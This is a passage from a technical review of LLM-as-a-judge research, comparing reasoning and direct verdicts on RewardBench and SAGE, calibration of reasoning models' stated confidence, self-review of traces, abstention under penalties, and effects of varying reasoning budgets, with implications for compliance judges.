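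| RewardBench category | Direct verdict | Direct verdict with a rubric | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points and took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Giving the direct judge seven worked examples added only 4.5 points and took seven to nine times as much. These results conflict with those for the 2024 models less than the paper's title suggests, because small models that name the better answer were also the group that gained from reasoning in the older experiment.

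The safety category is the most relevant to compliance. Its rubric describes what a correct refusal contains, penalises answers that hedge or amplify harmful content, and covers refusals of harmless requests. The 4-billion-parameter model scored almost 8 points higher with this rubric and no reasoning than it did in its reasoning mode, and the 1.7-billion model scored almost 13 points higher. The smallest model scored 44.0% with the rubric and 48.1% with reasoning, both worse than guessing, which contradicts Jayarao and colleagues' statement that the advantage holds across model sizes.

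Only the direct judge received the rubric, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning adds when a judge already has the rubric. DynaGuard gained almost nothing from reasoning about written policies. A clear statement of the standard may help a small judge more than a reasoning trace does.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts less sensitive to changes that should not affect them. The researchers added irrelevant statements to the prompt (for instance, that 90% of people prefer one of the answers), made the worse answer longer, or swapped the order of the answers. Averaged over six such tests, about 85% of verdicts stayed the same without reasoning and 91% with it. The largest gain, from 73.9% to 83.5%, came in the test that lengthened the worse answer.

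### Consistency without labels

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined consistency on a larger scale. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which makes 19,500 verdicts. The main measure is the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts in the two orders. The easy version uses answers from six models of different quality. The hard version uses six answers from one model, so the differences are small.

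The judges normally explained themselves before the verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction to give only the verdict. On the easy version, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent. On the hard version, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The table shows the share of conflicting pairs on the hard version for six of the judges, with the verdict-only result first. The last column covers only questions that test whether an answer follows precise instructions.

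| Judge | All questions | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.4% / 25.0% | 29.0% / 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.9% / 46.7% | 35.1% / 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% / 50.2% | 45.8% / 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 55.0% / 41.5% | 56.5% / 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% / 57.3% | 51.8% / 49.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.9% / 41.3% | 44.0% / 39.3% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges decline most without reasoning, while top-tier models hold steady or improve. The largest losses fit this description, but GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, became more consistent without reasoning. When both models gave explanations, DeepSeek-V3, their example of a top-tier model, was also less consistent than Qwen3-30B, their example of a weaker one.

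Explaining before the verdict had no clear benefit on precise instructions, the category closest to rule compliance. Seven of the 13 judges were more consistent with direct verdicts on the hard version, though the difference was negligible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On safety questions, nine of the 13 were less consistent without an explanation, and Qwen3-30B's share of conflicting pairs rose from 38% to 79%.

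The direct condition is less reliable for reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which probably still wrote a hidden trace.

Written criteria helped here too, reducing the share of conflicting pairs by 16.1% when a judge wrote a rubric for each question and then applied it to every pair. Feng and colleagues infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A compliance judge may already have less of this inconsistency because its criteria are fixed in advance.

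A judge can be perfectly consistent but inaccurate if it calls every pair a tie or makes the same mistake in both orders. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known answers, so more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. This correlation doesn't show whether a particular judge is more likely to be right when it repeats a verdict.

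### How a judge can improve and still become overconfident

A verdict is right or wrong depending on which side of 50% the score falls, and it is consistent if a second run falls on the same side. Neither accuracy nor consistency depends on how far the score is from 50%, so reasoning can improve both while narrowing the distribution.

Suppose a judge that answers without reasoning reports 80% confidence on each of 100 cases and gets 80 right. It is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. If its verdicts are drawn at random from its probabilities, two runs agree on 68% of cases. After reasoning, it reports 98% confidence, gets 82 right, and repeats its verdict on 95% of cases. Accuracy and consistency have improved, but the judge is overconfident by 16 points and its Brier score has worsened to 0.173.

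A large enough gain in accuracy from reasoning improves a judge's Brier score even if its scores become fully polarized. In the maths and code category, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 96.1% of the time after reasoning, so its Brier score would have been 0.039 if it had been completely certain of every verdict. The direct judge was wrong in 22.9% of cases. If it always states the option it finds more probable, each wrong verdict has a squared error of at least 0.25, so its Brier score would be at least 0.057.

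The safety figures are less conclusive. A judge that is always completely certain and is right 87.7% of the time has a Brier score of 0.123. A direct judge with 84.2% accuracy would score 0.133 if it reported 84.2% confidence every time, and less if it were more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones.

### Reading someone else's reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judges whether answers were correct, first showing them only the answer and then adding the reasoning trace of the model that wrote it. Reading another model's trace differs from a judge's own reasoning, but the task is a yes-or-no verdict on a single text, as in compliance judging. The judge has no source document or written rule to check the answer against.

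Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), and only 23.2% of its answers were correct. In the table, the result without the trace comes first. The rejection rates are calculated from the shares that Tu and colleagues report.

| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% / 33.2% | 50% / 14% | 16% / 4% |
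| GPT-4o | 74.0% / 74.0% | 70% / 71% | 11% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% / 76.2% | 55% / 77% | 9% / 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% / 84.0% | 71% / 92% | 9% / 44% |

Reading the reasoning trace misled Qwen3-8B, which accepted 88% of all answers, up from 58% without the trace. Tu and colleagues call accepting wrong answers "overconfidence", but they count verdicts and don't measure the judge's confidence. They suggest that a trace can remain coherent after an early factual error, and that a weak judge then accepts its wrong conclusion.

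The rise in agreement overstates Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Most of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have reached 76.8% agreement. After reading the trace, Claude rejected more wrong answers but also nearly half of the correct ones. Its recall minus its false-alarm rate, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on this measure from 0.46 to 0.52, while Qwen3-8B fell from 0.35 to 0.10.

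Results on other question sets also depend on the share of correct answers. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, Claude's agreement fell from 84.6% to 78.4% as it rejected more correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it accepted 99% of them.

Persuasive reasoning could also mislead strong judges. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of a Qwen3 model, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

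Tu and colleagues also altered the traces to find out what the judges were responding to. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts, which made the reasoning less fluent, nearly all judges rejected more answers. Replacing those facts with false ones increased the effect. The judges were therefore sensitive to both the content and the fluency of the reasoning. A judge's own trace is usually fluent, and if the judge treats fluency as evidence there too, a well-written but mistaken trace could make it more confident in the wrong verdict. The experiment doesn't test this, because the judges read traces that another model had written to support its answer.

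## Stated confidence of reasoning models on question answering

Research on stated confidence mostly uses questions with known answers, and two such studies appear to contradict each other. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models are usually overconfident, and that on some questions they become more overconfident when they reason longer.

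### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters each with ordinary models from the same families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, on which reasoning adds little accuracy. The other four come from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice tests that each supplied one set of maths questions and one of non-maths questions. They prompted every model to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten categories, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

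The ordinary models therefore also wrote some reasoning, so most of the comparisons are between short and long traces. The ordinary model comes first in the table.

| Pair | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill | 71.8% / 72.7% | 0.129 / 0.042 | 51.7% / 49.1% | 0.297 / 0.195 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 81.4% / 82.4% | 0.084 / 0.029 | 64.0% / 57.0% | 0.246 / 0.209 |
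| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% / 68.7% | 0.130 / 0.104 | 51.1% / 45.2% | 0.302 / 0.288 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off / on | 71.1% / 76.8% | 0.207 / 0.063 | 51.1% / 53.5% | 0.403 / 0.226 |

Higher accuracy can't explain all of these gains, because GLM-Z1 had a lower calibration error than GLM-4 on NonambigQA despite being 7 points less accurate. If both models were overconfident throughout, GLM-Z1's average confidence was about 11 points lower than GLM-4's.

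Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC (here, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) in 33 of 36 comparisons. The results in their appendix support only 32, because R1-Distill's ECE on the MMLU-Pro maths questions is slightly higher than Qwen2.5's. The reasoning model had the better Brier score in all 36.

The figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, wherever both appear, probably because of a copying error. The Qwen3 pair is the only one that compares a single model in two modes. Qwen3 has its own figures in a variant of the test where models chose a phrase with no number attached. There, reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the suspect figures.

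### What the models gain from considering alternatives

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to "slow thinking", meaning exploring other answers, checking and backtracking. When R1-Distill was asked to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500, it gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where the researchers interrupted its reasoning. Its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again after the model ruled him out.

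To see whether this happens in general, they cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace, except that Qwen3's ECE showed no significant trend. Ordinary models didn't improve, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning. Similarly, a short explanation worsened GPT-4o's squared error on MT-Bench.

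They then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces and gave the edited versions back to R1-Distill:

| Trace | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Assessment of confidence removed | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Hedges such as "I think" removed | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Alternatives and revisions removed | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
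| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The last row is the closest to a direct verdict here, and its calibration error is much higher than with the complete trace. Removing the alternatives and revisions raised the error almost as much, although stated confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than it did with no trace. The model's explicit assessment of its own confidence made little difference.

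Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA it almost always stated 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were mostly right. An operator who only wants to know which verdicts to review might not mind the overconfidence, since a threshold between the two values would still catch many of the errors.

The edits don't completely isolate the effect of alternatives, because pruning can also remove hedges. In the published example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the pruned trace loses both its hedges and its brief consideration of Sweden and Norway. Removing hedges alone produced roughly half of the increase in ECE on both question sets. Pruning also leaves only statements that support the final answer. The model's higher confidence after pruning fits one premise of the lock-in argument,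 that a model's confidence depends on how consistently the trace supports the answer. But complete traces of reasoning models often contain doubts, and the fall in AUROC after pruning suggests that those doubts appear more often when the answer is wrong.

All three non-reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested also became better calibrated when given three of R1-Distill's reasoning traces as examples in the prompt. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose by less than 3 percentage points. On the same dataset, ECE fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 for Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5.

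Forcing a model to continue reasoning was less successful and did not reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues did this by appending the word "Wait," to the end of a finished trace, sometimes for several rounds. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity. Perhaps the model had already considered the alternatives it could think of and the extra text repeated them, but they did not examine that text to check.

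Even the reasoning models rarely stated confidence below 55%. This is a serious limitation on NonambigQA, where R1-Distill got only 49% of answers right and should often have stated much lower confidence. Its confidence still varied more than that of Qwen2.5, which stated 85% or 95% for over 80% of TriviaQA questions.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five question sets. They used four prompts, which instructed the model to answer immediately, analyze the question step by step, give a confidence level for each step, or make five guesses with a confidence level for each. In every case the model also rated its confidence in its final answer from 0 to 100. The choice of prompt made little difference on average, probably because these models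 reason even when not prompted to.

All four models scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (academic and professional subjects), and were reasonably well calibrated there. Their accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It was below 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that GPT-4 had each answered wrongly at least once. On these three harder sets, the models still usually stated confidence above 85%. A model that stated such confidence on every SimpleQA question would be overconfident by more than 45 points.

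Gemini's accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1 across the five question sets. An overconfident model whose confidence never changed would produce the same correlation, because each point of accuracy lost would add a point of calibration error. Gemini's average confidence must therefore have depended very little on its accuracy. Claude was the best calibrated overall and had the weakest correlation, −0.69. Each correlation was calculated from only five question sets.

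Mei and colleagues also tested Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their abstract says that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but in the body they report better calibration on average. On GPQA, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Results on StrategyQA hardly changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by much more.

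The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals average confidence, and any increase in confidence raises it. Mei and colleagues give no matching figures for questions that a model always got right, where higher confidence would be an improvement. Like the false-alarm curves for safety judges, which rest on a similar selection, these figures can't show whether reasoning raised confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

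### How both results can hold

Mei and colleagues tested no non-reasoning models for comparison. The only figure they cite for one is a published ECE of "0.7" for an early version of GPT-4, which must mean 0.7% if it supports their point that GPT-4 was better calibrated. Their results show that reasoning models are overconfident on hard questions, but not that reasoning caused the overconfidence.

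R1-Distill's results on NonambigQA fit both papers. Its ECE of 0.195 is about a third lower than Qwen2.5's, but still large. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert-level questions. The thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ECE of 0.474, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary version, averaged over runs with heavy penalties for wrong answers. Reasoning reduced the calibration error by more than a third, but the model was still highly overconfident.

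Test difficulty explains much of the remaining difference. Models that rarely state confidence below 55% will look well calibrated on a test where they score 75% and badly calibrated on one where they score 35%.

The two studies also asked for confidence in different ways, and this may matter more than it seems. Yoon and colleagues offered ten categories in their main experiment, but in a side experiment they let models write any probability, as Mei and colleagues did. These are the NonambigQA results, with the ordinary model first:

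| Pair | ECE, ten categories | ECE, free number | AUROC, free number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.374 / 0.380 | 0.672 / 0.770 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.217 / 0.306 | 0.702 / 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.357 / 0.330 | 0.647 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off / on | 0.403 / 0.226 | 0.379 / 0.380 | 0.659 / 0.725 |

When models gave their confidence as a free number, only EXAONE-Deep kept an advantage in calibration error, and GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than GLM-4. On the easier TriviaQA, all four reasoning models kept their advantage, though R1-Distill's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.184. The most robust benefit of long reasoning in these experiments is that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably, which held in every pair on both question sets. Whether stated confidence matches accuracy depends on the question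 set and the prompt format.

Other work from 2026 is broadly consistent with this. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average, and confidence correlated more strongly with the probability of being right in reasoning models. Reasoning models also used a finer scale, with 61.1% of their stated confidence values being multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for ordinary chat models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another, before any training to correct its calibration.

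*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three sets of short questions, including TriviaQA, and found only minor differences. It attributes this to such questions needing little multi-step reasoning. However, Yoon and colleagues found sizeable gains on the same kind of question, so the size of the benefit is unsettled, even on datasets that both studies used.

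### Asking a model to find flaws in its own trace

If a model's first statement of confidence is too high, a second look might correct it. Mei and colleagues gave the question, answer and reasoning trace to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The preprint, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), describes this second reader as a fresh instance of the model. It could change the confidence but not the answer. They tried three prompts:

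- The mildest asked the model to think about the trace and showed it the original confidence.
- A stricter one asked it to identify flaws in the trace, again with the original confidence.
- The strictest asked for flaws and left the original confidence out.

The mildest prompt slightly increased the average calibration error over the three harder question sets. The other two prompts reduced it, most on SimpleQA, though the strictest slightly increased the error on StrategyQA. In one example, a model had dated an artwork commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. On the second reading, it described the date as based on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%.

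The method worked for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The share of answers Claude gave with 90 to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that undisclosed details of Claude's implementation may be responsible. They left Gemini out because they had too little access to its reasoning traces.

O3-mini and Claude both got one GPQA chemistry question wrong, but their confidence changed differently when they were prompted to review their answers. O3-mini started at 95% and stayed there under the mildest prompt, but fell to 75% and 80% under the two that asked it to look for flaws. Claude started at 90% and rose to 95% under all three prompts, after repeating the same argument and approving each step. A second reading can catch a gap in the argument, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will often accept its mistake again.

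It's also unclear how much the model really checks its answers. Asking it for flaws might lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce ECE on any test where it is overconfident. The slightly worse result on StrategyQA under the strictest prompt is consistent with this. A measure such as AUROC would help distinguish real checking from a general drop in confidence, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors for this experiment.

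### Whether models act on the confidence they state

If a judge itself decides which cases to pass to a human, that decision has to follow its confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with ten models, three question sets and a scoring rule stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile if

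$$c-(1-c)\lambda\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer if its confidence is at least 50% at a penalty of 1, about 91% at a penalty of 10, and about 99% at a penalty of 100.

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide made a negligible difference. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties ($\lambda$) of 10 or more. Scores are divided by $1+\lambda$, so the worst possible score is close to −1.

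| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.7% | 0.741 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.1% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 93.5% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |

The threshold greatly improved every model's score, but all ten scores were still negative, below the zero a model would get by abstaining from every question. The models' confidence was informative enough to help them avoid many errors, but it was too high for their answers to gain more points than they lost. On GPQA, an easier test for these models, the threshold also helped, and nine of the ten had positive scores averaged over all penalties.

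Two other studies found that models do act on their stated confidence in another sense, in that it predicts whether they withhold an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and state their confidence, then later asked them whether to show the answer to a user or withdraw it. The models included four reasoning models, each tested on four question sets. In 15 of these 16 combinations, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four of its models, even after accounting for token probabilities.

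These findings are compatible with those of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, because a model can withdraw the answers it is least confident about and still fail to withdraw more when the penalty for errors rises. The timing also differs, since Kumaran's models decided in a separate step, after being given the finished answer.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, because it predicted abstention better than correctness. Some of that difference would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, since a model that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold is using that confidence to decide. To address this, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In ordinary models, the remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance.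 The test is weaker for reasoning models, where token confidence was a poor guide to correctness and ranked right answers above wrong ones less well than stated confidence did in four of seven comparisons.

It is safer for the judge to report its confidence and for ordinary software to decide which cases go to a reviewer. The operator can then set the confidence threshold for review using the judge's record on labelled cases, instead of assuming the stated confidence is accurate.

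### From questions to rules

Factual questions have one correct answer, and Mei and colleagues assume this in their definition of calibration. Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to tasks where correctness is less clearly defined. Compliance verdicts are often such tasks. When reviewers disagree about what a rule means, checking a trace for factual mistakes won't correct the judge's overconfidence. The judge would have to consider how other people might read the rule, which none of these experiments tested.

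Some of the difficulties on question sets should matter less for a judge. A judge choosing between two verdicts never needs to state confidence below 50%, so the tendency to avoid values below 55% does little harm. The clustering of stated confidence above 85% remains a problem, and StrategyQA shows that it can occur with yes-or-no questions too.

The source of the error may matter more than the format. More reasoning mainly added confidence on SimpleQA, where a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned, but it improved both answers and calibration on GPQA. A judge given the rule and the whole text is usually closer to the GPQA case. For a rule such as "only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days", it can compare the dates if the conversation contains them. If the order date is missing, a long trace may lead the judge to guess, and the operator should expect overconfidence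 like that seen on SimpleQA.

The gain in ranking seems the most likely to carry over to judges, but perhaps only for stated confidence, because reasoning raised QwQ's recall on safety with stated confidence but lowered it with token confidence.

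## Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning

Suppose a judge reports 95% confidence in every verdict. On 100 easy cases it writes short reasoning traces and gets 95 right, and on 100 hard cases it writes long traces and gets 60 right. The judge looks perfectly calibrated when its traces are short and overconfident by 35 points when they are long. But length may have had no effect, because the difficulty of a case influences both how much the judge writes and how often it is wrong. An experiment can avoid this problem by running the same cases at several lengths. Difficulty is then equal at every length, so any change in calibration beyond chance comes from whatever the experimenter changed.

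### How researchers set the budget

Most ways of changing the length also change something else.

| Method | What the experimenter does | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Limits the number of reasoning tokens | A low cap can interrupt the reasoning |
| Effort setting | Chooses a level such as "low" or "high" | The system prompt or template |
| Early stopping | Cuts a finished trace and asks for the answer | The trace may end in mid-argument |
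| Forced continuation | Adds a word such as "Wait" when the model tries to stop | The added word hints at a mistake |
| Instruction | Asks for brief or thorough reasoning | The wording may also change how the model reasons |

Early stopping, which both *Mid-Think* (2026) and Yoon and colleagues used, comes closest to changing length alone, because every shorter trace is the beginning of the longer one. A token cap can have side effects. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) found that a cap of 13,000 tokens, with a grace period of 1,024, raised accuracy on several tests, and suggests that the cap may have stopped traces that were stuck repeating themselves. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) and *SLMJury* (2026) both found that a very small cap can leave a reasoning model used as a judge no tokens for its verdict.

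*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", bases its claims about the amount of reasoning only on comparisons between traces that differ just in length. It treats the on/off switch for reasoning and the effort levels of OpenAI's gpt-oss as different modes, because they also change the template or system prompt. The study also ran each item eight times and compared that item's longer traces with its shorter ones. This holds difficulty constant, but the experimenter doesn't assign the lengths. A trace may be long because it addresses a complication that doesn't come up in the other runs.

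Asking for a length in the prompt gives the least control over how long a model reasons. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on school maths problems to 256 tokens, and the model used 433. When it was asked for 1,024, it used 735. Quadrupling the requested length therefore made the reasoning only 1.7 times as long.

### Predicting how confident experts are

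*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and had to predict whether scientists had given each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. A second set contained 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had sorted into five groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic".

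To measure overconfidence, the researchers scored the climate labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer-hazard set, overconfidence rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% at 320 tokens. The researchers don't explain how they placed the five hazard groups on a scale made for four climate labels.

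Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% at reasoning budgets between 64 and 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% at 768. It recovered slowly above 8,192 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum budget. On the hazard set, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned, and was 62.2% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each climate figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the early gain could be chance. The later fall is larger, but 768 tokens was the worst of many budgets tried, so chance may have exaggerated the fall.

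Lacombe and colleagues conclude that overconfidence "worsens with longer thinking budgets". The increases they quantify all occur within the first 384 tokens, less than 2% of the range, and they show the larger budgets only in a graph. Their results are good evidence that a little reasoning raised the model's labels, but much weaker evidence that overconfidence kept growing with the budget.

Calibration in this experiment means agreement with the experts' stated confidence. The model predicts that confidence level but never reports how sure it is of its prediction. If it predicts "very high" for a statement that the experts rated "medium", it counts as overconfident, even if it gave its prediction only a 40% chance of being right. The closest equivalent in compliance work is a judge that rates texts as worse violations than the experts do. If the judge overrates every text by the same amount,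 an operator could correct for this by raising the threshold.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence matters more than the amount of reasoning. That may be true, but the IPCC prints the confidence label directly after each statement, so the model could have found the correct label by searching.

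### Knowledge questions and the decision to answer

Whether a model declines to answer is another sign of its confidence. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". To increase the amount of reasoning, they raised the effort setting or the thinking budget, or forced the model to continue reasoning up to 12 times, depending on the model.

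Beyond the lowest setting, more reasoning improved most models' accuracy little or not at all, and it often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly was about 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort. The model had left 95.0% of the questions it newly got wrong unanswered at low effort, and more than 85% on each of the other two sets.

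In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to date an award. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort its trace moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong, and referred to a CV and a website that the model could not open. Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. They add that wrong answers appear earlier in the trace at high effort, on average 17.2% of the way through instead of 45.7%. These percentages are relative to trace length, which differs greatly between effort levels. If the traces with wrong answers grew eightfold, like the model's reasoning overall, the wrong answer first appeared about three times as many tokens in, and the model then spent far more tokens elaborating on it.

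Other models declined to answer more often. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points with more effort, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by more than 12 points after forced continuation. About nine in ten of the eliminated errors became non-answers rather than correct answers.

Token caps explain part of the pattern for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a question about a bail bond, the model used up a budget of 256 tokens while still planning how to find the amount, and said it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and gave a wrong amount. The smaller budget prevented an error because it interrupted the model, not because the model recognised that it lacked the answer.

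Zhao and colleagues also compared no reasoning with a modest amount. The table gives some of their SimpleQA results, first without reasoning and then with it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% / 41.4% | 24.5% / 14.9% | 55% / 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% / 22.4% | 29.1% / 48.1% | 70% / 68% |
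| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% / 3.3% | 77.1% / 30.0% | 95% / 90% |

GPT-5's answers became much more reliable. Gemini's were about as unreliable as before, but it gave many more of them. Qwen3-8B learned almost nothing from reasoning except to stop guessing. The number of wrong answers depends on two quantities that can move separately:

$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{answers})\times P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answers})$$

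The study didn't record the models' confidence, so it can't show how far that confidence was from their accuracy. If a judge that can refer doubtful cases to a reviewer behaved like gpt-oss-20b, it would refer fewer cases and give more wrong verdicts.

### Does the limit on knowledge apply to judges?

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. If $I$ is the information the model holds about the answer and $m$ is the number of equally likely answers, then

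$$P(\text{no correct answer})\ge 1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

With no information and 1,000 possible answers, the model fails at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons. For a verdict with two options, the inequality's lower bound on the failure rate is zero or less, so it doesn't limit how accurate the judge can be.

The limit also matters less when the model can look up evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions that require hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. A compliance case that lacks a necessary fact, such as the order date in a return dispute, resembles the test without the search tool.

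### The "Calibration Drift" experiment

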